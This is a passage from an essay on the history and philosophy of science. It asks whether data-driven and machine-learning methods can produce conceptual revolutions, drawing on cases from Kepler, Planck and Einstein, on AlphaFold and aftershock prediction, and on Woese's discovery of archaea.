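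Kepler could tell from the error that the circle, the equant or both were wrong, but not what should replace them. For that he relied on physics. Years before he saw Tycho's data, he had concluded that the sun drives the planets, so he measured Mars's orbit from the sun rather than from the centre of the earth's orbit, as Copernicus and Tycho had. Measured this way, the orbit soon turned out to lie in a plane with a constant tilt, which removed the complicated oscillations that Ptolemy and Copernicus had needed to explain latitudes. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), he supposed that the sun turns and sweeps the planets along with a magnetic force that weakens with distance. This led him to the rule that a line from the sun to the planet covers equal areas in equal times.

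The shape of the orbit was much harder to find. For an ellipse, the short axis is √(1 − e²) times the long one, where e measures how far the sun lies from the centre. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) gives Kepler's value for Mars as about 0.0926, so

√(1 − 0.0926²) ≈ 0.9957.

Mars's orbit is less than half a per cent narrower than a circle. Kepler first tried an egg-shaped curve and found that the true path lay midway between it and the circle. He then noticed that the gap between the circle and the orbit, about 430 parts in 100,000, was almost exactly the amount by which the secant of a certain angle exceeds 1. The angle is the largest one between the sun and the centre of the orbit as seen from Mars, and its secant is 1.00429. In the chapter that *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) translates, he describes how this led him to a rule for the planet's distances.

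Kepler used that rule to construct a "puffy-cheeked" curve, which agreed with Tycho's observations to within their accuracy. He rejected it because he made a mistake in working out its consequences. He realised that an ellipse would also fit, but was unhappy with it until he saw how his magnetic force could produce one. The observations had ruled out the circle but fit at least two other curves, and Kepler chose between them because of an error and a false theory of magnetism.

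The precision of Tycho's data may also have been lucky. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* reports an argument that coarser data would not have excluded a circle, while finer data would have shown the small disturbances caused by the other planets, so no simple curve would have fitted. This argument probably exaggerates the problem with finer data, since later astronomers treated the disturbances as corrections to an ellipse, but they knew what to correct for from Newton's theory.

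Kepler's *Astronomia nova* (1609) reads like a chronological account of his search, including the false starts. According to the Tufts notes, however, his manuscripts show a different route, and the book seems to have persuaded nobody but Kepler. His planetary tables of 1627 did more to persuade astronomers. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the sun on the day Kepler had predicted, and an astronomer could appreciate that success without accepting Kepler's magnetic explanation of planetary motion.

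### Planck's formula and the quantum

A black body absorbs all the radiation that falls on it, and the radiation it gives off depends only on its temperature. Until 1900 a law proposed by Wilhelm Wien seemed to describe that radiation well. In modern notation it is

ρ = (8πhν³/c³) e^(−hν/kT),

where ρ is the energy density at frequency ν, T the absolute temperature, c the speed of light, and h and k constants. Physicists had tested it mainly at short wavelengths. In 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured much longer ones, from 30 to 60 thousandths of a millimetre, at temperatures from 200 to 1,500 °C. They found that the energy there rises in simple proportion to the temperature, which Wien's law does not allow.

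The range of wavelengths measured mattered more than the number of measurements. At 1,500 °C, the energy given by Wien's law is less than 2 per cent below the modern value at a wavelength of 0.002 mm, but only about 15 per cent of the modern value at 0.05 mm. Many more measurements at short wavelengths would still have supported the law.

Rubens told Planck the result on Sunday 7 October. According to *The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck*, Planck had a new formula that same day and sent it to Rubens on a postcard. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) reports that he worked on the formula for several days. He presented it on 19 October.

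Planck did fit a formula to data, but his earlier theory determined what kind of formula he looked for. He had been studying resonators, idealised vibrating charges that exchange energy with the radiation. If U is a resonator's average energy and S its entropy, thermodynamics requires dS/dU = 1/T. Wien's law then implies

d²S/dU² = −k/(hνU),

while the new measurements imply

d²S/dU² = −k/U².

Planck wrote down a simple expression that comes close to Wien's when U is small and to the new one when U is large:

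d²S/dU² = −k/[U(hν + U)].

Integrating it and converting the resonator's energy into the energy of the radiation gives

ρ = (8πhν³/c³) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

This is Planck's law, which matched both the old and the new measurements. In his 1920 Nobel lecture, Planck said that even a perfectly accurate formula would have had only limited value as "a happily chosen interpolation formula" (quoted in *Heuristic Derivation of Blackbody Radiation Laws using Principles of Dimensional Analysis*, 2008).

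The measurements that set Planck on the way to quantum theory contradicted Wien's law but not classical physics. The discrepancy was at low frequencies, and *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* points out that classical physics describes the results there perfectly. Classical physics cannot explain why the radiation dies away at high frequencies, but physicists had been measuring that for years without alarm because Wien's law fitted it.

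Planck then tried to derive his formula. On 14 December he presented a calculation that divided the resonators' energy into elements of size hν. Textbooks usually date quantum theory from that day, on the assumption that Planck meant a resonator could hold only whole numbers of these elements. Kuhn's *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978) rejected that assumption and argued that the elements were only a mental division of a continuous energy range.

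van Dongen (2020), in *In Europe*, reconstructs the quarrel that followed between Kuhn and his friend Martin Klein, whose account historians had accepted until then. Klein held that the formula forced discrete energies on Planck. In Boltzmann's similar calculations the energy elements finally shrink to nothing, but Planck had overlooked that step, and he kept the elements because they gave the right answer. Kuhn objected that Planck lectured in 1906 as if energy were continuous, so Klein's version made him reverse himself without explanation. Klein replied that Planck had studied more of Boltzmann in the meantime and wavered between the two views. He also disliked Kuhn's claim that some of Planck's sentences and formulas "need not be read literally".

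Kuhn had reason to prefer an account in which Planck reasoned consistently within classical physics, because he taught students to look for readings that make sense of a great scientist's odd passages. That method can make a scientist seem less confused than he was. Still, van Dongen reports that most specialists now find Kuhn's account the more convincing. *Planck's radiation law, the light quantum, and the prehistory of indistinguishability* (2017) cites the historian Stephen Brush's dry remark that Kuhn's reading is generally accepted by those who have read Planck's 1900 papers. Planck's notes are lost, so the question may stay open.

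The dispute has little effect on what we can conclude about the role of data. Both sides agree that Einstein made the discreteness unmistakable in 1905 and 1906 by working out what the formula implied. The concept came more than five years after the fit if Kuhn is right, and within weeks if Klein is right, but even then it came from the attempt to derive the formula and not from the fit itself.

*Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* finds no sign that the formula's success had an immediate impact on other physicists. Many took the quantum seriously only after Einstein applied it to a different subject, the heat needed to warm a solid by one degree. He predicted in 1907 that this heat capacity should fall towards zero at low temperatures, and by 1911 Walther Nernst's measurements broadly supported him.

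### Mercury and general relativity

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, moves around the sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers observe a shift of about 574 arcseconds per century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of them. At the remaining 43 arcseconds per century, the perihelion would take more than 8,000 years to move one degree.

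As with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time close to the sun. Nobody found it. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. If the force falls off as 1/r^(2+δ) and not as 1/r², the perihelion turns by roughly πδ radians in each orbit. Mercury needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, so

δ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷,

and the exponent becomes 2.00000016. This is what a curve fitter would do with a single misfit, and it explained Mercury exactly. But the same exponent should also have moved the moon's perigee, and Ernest Brown's improved theory of the moon's motion later ruled that out.

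Einstein started elsewhere. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, follows his path in order to ask what AI could invent, and relies on the historian John Norton for its stages. In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his theory of 1905, in which no influence travels faster than light. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the two theories did not fit together. Einstein was also struck by a familiar fact. For a body falling near the ground, Newton's theory gives

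mᵢ(d²x/dt²) = m_g g,

where x is the distance fallen, g the strength of gravity, mᵢ the mass that resists acceleration and m_g the mass on which gravity acts. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are always equal. Newton had confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later to about one part in a billion.

In Newton's theory the equality is a coincidence. Einstein took it to mean that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so someone in a small closed box cannot tell whether the box is resting on the ground or accelerating through empty space. He concluded that gravity should bend light and slow clocks. By 1912 he had realised that he needed the mathematics of curved space, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it.

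Zahavy argues that no method driven by prediction error would have taken this route, because Newton's theory had almost no error to reduce. That seems right about the errors, but it understates the role of data. Einstein had plenty of data, though nearly all of it agreed with existing theories. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was among the most precisely tested facts in physics, and special relativity drew on decades of work on electricity and light.

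Mercury served him as a check. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that his draft theory gave only 18 arcseconds per century, and he kept the theory anyway. He gave it up in 1915, when he had also found that it could not handle rotation and that his argument for its uniqueness was flawed. On 18 November he showed that his revised equations produce an advance per orbit of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

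where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, a half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. With 415 orbits in a century, the total is 43 arcseconds. Hall had chosen his exponent to give this answer, while Einstein's formula contains nothing that one can adjust.

Astronomers also used general relativity to decide where to look for new evidence. The theory predicts that starlight grazing the sun will bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and their result did more than Mercury's orbit to make the theory famous.

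### What the four cases have in common

Kepler and Planck each found a formula that outlasted his explanation of it. Physicists kept Kepler's ellipse but dropped his magnetic explanation, and they kept Planck's law regardless of what he had believed about his resonators. The concepts that now explain the two formulas came later, from Newton and Einstein. Fitting formulas to data can therefore contribute to a revolution before anyone has the new concept, by giving later theorists something exact to explain.

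Copernicus and Einstein each began from a regularity that the old theory contained but did not explain. In Ptolemy's system, the sun's yearly motion reappears in the motion of every planet, and in Newton's, inertial and gravitational mass are always equal. A program that looked only for mismatches between theory and data would have missed both regularities. One that looked for unexplained coincidences might have flagged them, along with many meaningless ones.

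These four cases cannot show how revolutions usually happen. Historians and philosophers study them because they are famous, and they are famous partly because a bold idea turned out to be right. Kepler also had a bold idea that was wrong. In 1596 he explained the number and spacing of the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. All but one of the distances agreed to within about 5 per cent, and he was overjoyed. A fair estimate of how often conviction succeeds when the data don't settle the question would have to count such failures, but most of them are forgotten. All four cases also come from astronomy and physics, where a few exact numbers can decide a great deal, and none of the four men had a machine that could search through thousands of alternative formulas.

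## Whether a data-driven method can leave the concepts it starts from

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in an essay called "The End of Theory" that scientists with enough data can learn from it directly, without building models. One of his examples was the biologist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. Venter could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived, only that their DNA was unlike anything in the database.

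Venter could not have counted new species without the concept of a species and some rule for how much the DNA of two species must differ. He added organisms to an old classification, just as astronomers had added Neptune to the known planets. This is evidence against Anderson's view, which implies that scientists who work this way are free of any framework because they do not need its concepts.

### Gray's fourth paradigm

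Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, had made a more careful claim a year earlier. In a talk printed in *The Fourth Paradigm* (Hey, Tansley and Tolle, 2009), he divided the history of science into four "science paradigms". A thousand years ago, science described natural phenomena. Theory came in over the last few hundred years and computer simulation over the last few decades. In the fourth paradigm, instruments or simulations produce the data, software processes them, and the scientist looks at the result only near the end.

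Gray used "paradigm" to mean a style of research, and these styles do not displace one another as Kuhn's paradigms do. He expected the fourth to "unify theory, experiment, and simulation", and an astronomer can use all four without contradicting herself. Knies (2009), announcing the book for Microsoft, called data exploration the "evolutionary next step". Two groups could work in Gray's fourth paradigm and still hold incommensurable theories.

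Gray also said that scientists can exchange data by computer only if they have a standard representation of "what a gene is or what a galaxy is", so his way of working needs agreed concepts from the start. The book's foreword traces the division between analysing data and creating theories to Kepler's work on Tycho's catalogue. Kepler is an odd example of this division, because he relied on a theory of magnetism to choose between curves that fitted the catalogue equally well.

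### Why data are not enough

Suppose a chemist describes gases by three yes-or-no properties: whether they have a colour, whether they smell, and whether they dissolve in water. That makes eight kinds of gas. She has found out whether a candle burns in six of them and wants to predict the other two. The answers could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no, and her six results are compatible with all four. Whatever she predicts, she will be right about both gases in one case, about one gas in two cases, and about neither in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, her average is

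(2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1

correct answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

In 1996 David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, known as the "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method beats any other on cases outside its training data. A method does better than chance only when its inductive bias suits the world it is applied to. The chemist's program might, for example, favor rules that mention only one property, and it will succeed if nature follows such rules.

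*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews 2025) uses this theorem against Anderson's claim that data can speak for themselves. Machine learning is a form of induction, and philosophers since Hume have agreed that induction needs assumptions that go beyond the observations. That seems decisive against Anderson's claim, but the theorem does not show that the assumptions have to come from chemistry. A preference for short rules, for example, is an assumption about patterns in general, not about gases.

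Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, insist on this difference. They use "domain-theory" for the knowledge and vocabulary of the science in question, and argue that people can build and train a model with almost none of it. The same procedure for reducing a loss works on images, patients or stars. Termine and his co-authors agree with Andrews, though, that scientists need domain-theory to use the model in their research.

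Domain-theory also tends to come in with the data. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli has studied how biologists prepare data for large shared databases. Curators attach standard terms to each entry so that others can find it. In a 2012 paper, Leonelli argued that such a system of terms is itself a kind of theory, because it states what biologists currently take to exist. As Andrews summarises her work, she found no stage of research at which data are unaffected by what scientists already believe and want to know. Even physicists who cool an instrument to reduce noise from heat rely on a theory of what they are measuring.

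Some experiments keep only a tiny fraction of their data. In *What Good is a Theory?*, a reply to Anderson, Carroll (2008) noted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would generate about 10 petabytes of data per second but store only about 15 petabytes a year, equal to a second and a half of output. A fast filter called the trigger selects which collisions to keep. Physicists write its rules, so a kind of collision that nobody thought of may never reach the dataset.

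The mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo added a different objection in 2017. They pointed out that any large enough dataset must contain regular patterns, whatever it is about. For example, mark each of nine days as wet or dry. However the weather turns out, three equally spaced days will match. Eight days are not enough, because the sequence

wet, wet, dry, dry, wet, wet, dry, dry

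avoids it. But a wet ninth day matches the first and fifth, and a dry one matches the seventh and eighth. A theorem by Bartel van der Waerden guarantees matching runs of any length if the record is long enough. For six equally spaced days it takes 1,132.

Calude and Longo concluded that finding a pattern is not evidence of a law, since random numbers would contain patterns too. The risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a law is greater in practice than their theorems imply, because chance produces many patterns that no theorem guarantees. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs. If one pair in a thousand looks strongly correlated by chance, an analyst will find about 500 such pairs, and with ten thousand variables about 50,000. The usual remedy is to check a pattern on new data, where most chance patterns disappear. The objection therefore applies to Anderson, who thought correlation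 was enough, but much less to anyone who tests what the program finds.

### AlphaFold and the islands of cells

Andrews blames claims like Anderson's on a "theory-free ideal", the belief that science becomes more objective as researchers remove theory from it. Andrews argues that this ideal is harmful as well as mistaken, because researchers who think they have made no assumptions do not examine the ones they have made. Andrews supports this with two cases from biology.

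The successful one is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program, which largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but working out how the chain folds was very hard. AlphaFold's designers borrowed an idea from the study of evolution. If two distant positions in a protein's chain tend to change together across many species, they probably touch when the protein folds.

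AlphaFold starts with a table of related sequences, the known shapes of similar proteins, and a second table about pairs of positions. It passes both tables through 48 stages, using each to refine the other, and then calculates where the atoms are. It feeds the result back in and repeats the process three times. In training, the loss function penalised amino acids that pointed the wrong way and bonds with an impossible geometry. The designers built knowledge of biology and chemistry into the data, the architecture and the training, and checked the results against shapes that other scientists had measured.

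The failure comes from single-cell transcriptomics, the study of which genes are active in individual cells. A dataset may cover thousands of genes in millions of cells. Many researchers reduce the thousands of gene measurements to a few dozen variables, then use t-SNE or UMAP to plot those in two dimensions. The cells appear in coloured clusters, which researchers take for groups with similar gene activity. Supporters recommended this procedure as free of human bias.

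Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the procedure in 2021 on a known shape. They could not recognise the shape in the resulting picture, which also contained groups that were not in the original. Some distortion is unavoidable when a flat picture represents a space with many more dimensions. At most three points can be the same distance from one another on a sheet of paper, compared with 1,001 in a space of a thousand dimensions.

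Besides their use of theory, the two cases differ in the data available. AlphaFold's designers had measured shapes to train and test on, whereas nobody had correct answers to check the islands of cells against. That difference might explain much of the contrast, so the cases are weak evidence that theory made one succeed and its absence made the other fail. AlphaFold was a huge advance, but its output uses existing concepts, since it gives positions for atoms that biochemists already had names for. The islands of cells look much more like new kinds, but some of them were artefacts.

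### Ratti's three grades of novelty

In *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, Ratti (2020) asked how far a program could change molecular biology, particularly genomics, and distinguished three grades of novelty. In the weakest, biologists add a model to a family of models they already accept, for instance after a program suggests that a familiar mechanism also operates in some disease. In the middle grade, they have to revise the family itself. In the strongest, they change the background theory they use to conceptualise what they study, which comes closest to a revolution in Kuhn's 1990 sense of the word.

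Ratti thinks machine learning can achieve only the weakest grade, for reasons that Champion sets out in *Strong Novelty Regained*. Ratti rules out the strongest grade because biologists have to use existing concepts to label the examples or, if there are no labels, to interpret the groups that a program finds. The middle grade is possible in principle, but in practice biologists judge an unexpected output by existing theory and will distrust it if the two conflict. Ratti still thinks the programs are useful because they can search more systematically than people do through the hypotheses that a theory allows.

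His reason for excluding the middle grade is about biologists, and it would apply equally to an unexpected result from a laboratory experiment. Scientists generally distrust such results too, and are usually right to, but they have sometimes revised the theory in response. More recently, Ratti (2026) has written about "epistemic control", the human oversight that keeps badly designed tools from leading research astray. Such oversight would have helped with the islands of cells, but it could also lead scientists to discard a correct result that current theory cannot accommodate.

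### Boge on prediction without understanding

Ratti worries that a program contains too many of the old concepts, but in 2022 Florian Boge raised almost the opposite worry, that a deep network contains too few concepts of any kind. Each symbol in an equation for a pendulum stands for something, such as a length or an angle, but the numbers inside a trained network need not stand for anything. It is also hard to tell which features of the data the network's predictions depend on. To learn about nature from the network, scientists must already have concepts for its inputs and outputs, and must know enough to connect the two with a mechanism.

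An older formula shows the gap he has in mind. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a rule for the wavelengths λ of the visible light that hydrogen gives off. In modern notation it is

1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²),

where R is a constant and n is 3, 4, 5 and so on. With n = 3 it gives 656 billionths of a metre, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Nobody knew why it worked until 1913, when Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. For 28 years physicists could predict the lines and not explain them. Like Kepler's ellipse, though, the rule was short and gave a later theorist something definite to explain. A network trained on the same lines might predict them just as well while spreading the pattern over thousands of weights.

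Boge thought networks might provoke a radical conceptual shift, but that in an exploratory field with little theory to guide interpretation, someone would need to have the right "exotic" ideas to make sense of the output. In 2022 he could assume that this would be a person. Language models can now suggest interpretations too, though a suggestion drawn from existing literature may not supply the missing idea.

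The gap Boge describes between prediction and understanding is also not universal. Fridolin Gross finds that molecular biologists often combine machine learning with traditional methods to explain something, and that this can give real insight into causes. Boge's own account would lead us to expect this, because molecular biologists have plenty of background theory with which to interpret a network. Gross's finding does not help with the rarer case where the background theory itself needs replacing.

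### Champion's reply

Champion combines the views of Ratti and Boge into what she calls the "Concept-free Design Argument":

1. Strong novelty is a change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena.
2. If people use prior conceptualisations of the phenomena to design a model, the model does not stimulate or generate significant conceptual change.
3. So design choices that build in prior conceptualisations limit strong novelty.

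She first rejects the second premise. People build old concepts into a program mainly through its labels and its inductive bias. But a label may be provisional. Physicists can train a program with only two labels, "background" and "anomaly", and then look through the anomalies for traces of new particles. Scientists can also use a rough label to find examples, use those examples to improve the label, and repeat. And a label may identify something without explaining it. Chemists in the 1770s could all identify a roasted metal, but they disagreed about what roasting does to a metal.

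Champion answers that researchers have to find out by experiment which built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, help a program make discoveries. The same question arises for networks trained to predict orbits, and it may have no general answer. Building in familiar concepts might even help, if it makes the program easier to interpret.

She objects to the first premise, arguing that science advances in other important ways. A result may surprise experts who had thought it impossible. It may also reduce their uncertainty about whether an idea is worth pursuing, or draw their attention to something nobody had considered.

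Her example of surprise comes from quantum optics. Mario Krenn and his colleagues used a program to search for arrangements of crystals, prisms and other parts that produce high-dimensional entanglement, a quantum connection between particles of light that involves many distinguishable states. The program was allowed two crystals. The physicists thought each could produce entanglement in three dimensions, so they expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found an arrangement with ten. When they studied it, they realised that the two crystals could also fire together in a way they had not counted. They named the principle and applied it to other experiments. This is a clear case of a machine finding something that experts had ruled out, although the program searched designs rather than data, and physicists had used the underlying technique for other purposes since 1991.

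Her example of something nobody had considered comes from Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who trained a network on more than fifty thousand arrests in a North Carolina county to predict whether a judge would keep a defendant in jail before trial. Much of the network's success came from the defendants' photographs. To find out what in the photographs it was responding to, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except that the network gave one a much higher chance of detention. People without legal expertise described the faces with the lower chance as "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced". Other people then rated the real photographs for these features, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The network found a pattern that earlier research had missed, and people named it with existing English words.

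Champion's last form of novelty is learning that is independent of "local theory", the theory that picks out or explains the thing under study. In 1998, for example, biologists measured how the activity of every yeast gene rises and falls as the cell divides. They knew from background theory that gene activity was worth measuring, but they started with no hypotheses about particular genes and formed them from the results. This distinction makes data-driven research look much less tied to existing ideas than Ratti suggests. But a revolution in Kuhn's sense usually affects the background theory, and these biologists relied on that theory completely.

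### Predicting where aftershocks will strike

Champion's main example for both halves of her reply is a network that predicts where earthquake aftershocks occur. The labels record only whether a place had an aftershock. They leave open how aftershocks depend on the main earthquake, which is what interests seismologists.

On the standard theory, a large earthquake changes the forces on the surrounding faults, and aftershocks happen where it pushes a fault closer to slipping. Seismologists measure this by the change in Coulomb stress,

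ΔC = Δτ + μΔσ,

where Δτ is the change in the force per unit area pushing the two sides of a fault past each other, Δσ the change in the force per unit area pulling them apart, and μ depends on friction. Aftershocks should be common where ΔC is positive and rare where it is negative.

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and her colleagues divided the ground around many large earthquakes into blocks five kilometres on a side. They calculated how the stress in each block had changed and trained a neural network to predict from these changes which blocks would have aftershocks. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random block with an aftershock above a random block without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the blocks by Coulomb stress gave 0.583, while the network's ranking gave 0.849.

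Champion, following the philosopher Eamon Duede, sees this as a large reduction in uncertainty. Seismologists now had reason to think a much better theory was possible. DeVries and her colleagues then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that each accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. One was the sum of the sizes of the stress changes, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

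Later criticism weakened the case for the network. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo pointed out that several of the same researchers had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017 using those simple quantities without a network. Mignan and Broccardo matched the performance of the network, which had 13,451 parameters, with a standard statistical formula that had two. Their AUC rose slightly, to 0.86, when they used only the distance from the fault and how far it had slipped instead of the calculated stresses. The data scientist Rajiv Shah also objected that the training and test data overlapped, which tends to inflate scores.

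The likely explanation is distance from the fault. Stress changes of either sign are largest near the fault, and aftershocks are most common there. The Coulomb theory ranks some nearby ground lowest because the stress there fell, but aftershocks occur in much of it anyway. Any measure that ignores the sign roughly ranks the blocks by distance.

Champion's point about labels still holds despite this criticism. "Aftershock" is an old concept, but using it did not stop researchers from finding that the favoured theory of aftershocks predicted them badly. In Kuhn's terms, the analysis helped expose an anomaly. But researchers had exposed it without the network, and the case contains no conceptual change. One of the three quantities that accounted for the network's predictions was a measure engineers had used for a century to predict when metal will give way, and distance is an even older concept.

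### What the program does and what people do

Champion is right that a result can matter a great deal without changing any concepts, as AlphaFold shows. But the argument is about scientific revolutions, and its first premise is close to a definition, because Kuhn came to use "revolution" to mean a change in a science's kinds. Her other forms of novelty therefore do not refute that premise, and whether the argument succeeds depends on the second.

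That premise combines two claims, that a program built on old concepts cannot stimulate a conceptual change and that it cannot generate one. The first claim is false. Tycho believed the earth stood still when he recorded the positions of the planets, and most of the chemists who weighed roasted metals believed in phlogiston. If results obtained with old concepts could never prompt new ones, no observation would have contributed to a revolution. Boge accepts that such results can prompt new concepts, so the premise is stronger than he needs.

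The claim about generating a change is harder to judge. A program that sorts cases under fixed labels can output only those labels, but a clustering program forms groups without them. If someone in 2005 had made a table of the bodies that orbit the sun, with columns for how round each one is and how much other material shares its orbit, a clustering program might well have grouped Pluto with Ceres, as astronomers did the next year. So a program can produce a grouping that puts together things the old groups kept apart, even though people chose every column with the old kinds in mind. But that grouping, like the astronomers' decision, would not have made the old and new vocabularies incommensurable.

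Suppose a follower of Ptolemy had made a table of the seven planets he recognised, with a column for whether each sometimes moves backwards against the stars. All do except the sun and the moon, so clustering would separate those two from the other five. Copernicus's classification does the same, but it also groups the earth with the five. Clustering could not do that, because the earth has no row in the table. Nobody could just add one, because the table describes how bodies move across the sky as seen from the earth, and the earth does not move across its own sky. Someone would first have to think of describing all the motions from another place.

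This obstacle does not depend on labels, and adding more columns to the table would not remove it. *How scientists are brought back into science* (Boon, 2020) separates the tasks for which machine learning is useful from those that need human scientists. In every example here, deciding what counts as a case, what point of view to describe it from, and what a new grouping means all seem to be tasks for humans. This describes how people have used these programs so far. A program could also search through different viewpoints if its designers let the viewpoint vary, but an astronomer who was sure that the earth stood still would have had little reason to do so.

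## Scientific classifications revised from large datasets

In 1957 the microbiologists Roger Stanier, Michael Doudoroff and Edward Adelberg dismissed any attempt at a natural classification of bacteria as "a waste of time", in a passage quoted in *The evolution of the tree of life*. Microbiologists could sort bacteria by shape or by what they fed on, but nobody could tell which groups reflected ancestry. Twenty years later, they built a family tree by comparing molecules and found an unexpected new division of life.

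Biologists at the time recognised two basic kinds of organism: eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, whose cells have a nucleus, and prokaryotes, whose cells do not. They classed all prokaryotes as bacteria.

### Comparing ribosomal RNA

Carl Woese, a biophysicist at the University of Illinois, wanted to work out how bacteria are related. He started from Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling's 1960s proposal that if a molecule changes at a fairly steady rate, the differences between two species' versions of it show how long ago their lines separated. Woese needed a slowly changing molecule found in every organism, so he chose the RNA of the ribosome, the structure in which cells build proteins.

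Fry (2024), in *The discovery of archaea*, describes the procedure. Woese's group fed microbes radioactive phosphorus, extracted an RNA molecule about 1,500 letters long, and cut it with an enzyme. RNA has four letters, A, C, G and U, and the enzyme cuts after every G:

AUCCUAGCAG → AUCCUAG + CAG.

Woese's group separated the fragments on paper, sequenced each one and listed them in a catalogue for the organism. Reading one pattern took Woese most of a day.

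To compare two organisms, the group used only fragments of at least six letters. Each fragment has a single G, at its end, so there are only 3² = 9 possible fragments of three letters, and two unrelated organisms will share many of them by chance. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible fragments of six letters, so a match means more. The similarity of organisms A and B is

S = 2N_AB / (N_A + N_B),

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of letters in the longer fragments of each catalogue, and N_AB is the number in the fragments they share. If the catalogues contain 400 and 500 such letters and share 90, then S = 180/900 = 0.2. Identical catalogues score 1.

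### The methane-producers

By 1976 the group had catalogues for about 60 bacteria. It then turned to methanogens, microbes that live without oxygen and make methane from carbon dioxide. In June, Woese noticed that the first pattern from a methanogen lacked two spots that had appeared for every prokaryote examined so far. He told his colleague Ralph Wolfe that methanogens were not bacteria, but Wolfe replied that of course they were, because they looked like bacteria.

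Woese and Fox (1977), in *Phylogenetic structure of the prokaryotic domain*, compared thirteen catalogues, including four from methanogens. The lowest and highest similarities were:

| | Eukaryotes | Typical bacteria | Methanogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.29–0.36 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Typical bacteria | | 0.19–0.34 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Methanogens | | | 0.24–0.51 |

By this measure, methanogens were about as far from ordinary bacteria as from yeast. Woese and Fox proposed that they belonged to a third primary group, the "archaebacteria", later renamed archaea. They noted that the table could not show the order in which the three lines had branched, because RNA may change faster in one line than in another. They also cited evidence from outside the comparison, including that methanogens' cell walls lacked peptidoglycan, the usual material of bacterial walls, and that their chemistry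 for making methane seemed to be unique.

Duckweed, a plant, appears twice in the data. RNA from the main body of its cells falls among the eukaryotes, while RNA from its chloroplasts, the parts that capture light, falls among the bacteria. Woese and Fox counted the chloroplasts separately because they descend from bacteria that once lived independently. This meant classifying lines of descent rather than whole organisms, a choice they could not have derived from the catalogues.

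Many microbiologists were hostile. When the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, the Nobel laureate Salvador Luria rang Wolfe and told him to dissociate himself from "this nonsense". Opinion changed as other laboratories found that archaea also have unusual membranes, and that the enzyme they use to copy DNA into RNA resembles the eukaryotic one. Salt-loving microbes and some that live in hot acid turned out to belong to the group too. According to Fry, most scientists had accepted the new classification by the end of the 1980s.

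Fry describes the discovery as an anomaly that came up during normal science, which seems right. Nobody could have noticed the two missing spots without dozens of earlier patterns that had them. Researchers had collected the data to fill in the accepted classification, but the data exposed a fault in it.

### Mayr and Woese on what a classification is for

In 1990 Woese, Otto Kandler and Mark Wheelis formally divided life into three "domains", Bacteria, Archaea and Eucarya. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr objected. In *Two empires or three?* (1998), he compared the discovery of archaea to finding a new continent but argued that they belonged with the bacteria in one of two "empires", the prokaryotes.

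Mayr regarded a classification as a system for storing and retrieving information, like the arrangement of books in a library. He thought it worked best if groups of the same rank were about equally large and varied. By his count, biologists had described about 175 kinds of archaea and 10,000 bacteria, while there were probably more than 30 million species of eukaryotes. He thought it absurd to give archaea the same rank as all eukaryotes, from yeast to hummingbirds. He also held that rank should depend on how much organisms differ, and not only on when their ancestors separated.

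He had genetic evidence too. In one archaeon whose complete genome was available, 44 per cent of the proteins were clearly closer to bacterial proteins and 13 per cent to eukaryotic ones. Of those that could be assigned either way, the bacterial share was

44/(44 + 13) ≈ 77 per cent.

Woese replied the same year that a classification is "an overarching evolutionary theory that guides our thinking and experimentation" (quoted in van der Gulik, Hoff and Speijer, 2017, *In defence of the three-domains of life paradigm*). He thought it had to show how organisms are related, even if the resulting groups were very unequal.

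The two men agreed about most of the facts. Mayr accepted that archaea were a distinct group and that eukaryotes had an archaeal root, so more sequence data could not have settled their argument about rank. They disagreed about the purpose of a classification, which makes this a good example of methodological incommensurability. Both purposes were reasonable. A doctor or a student may well care more about whether a cell has a nucleus than about its ancestry.

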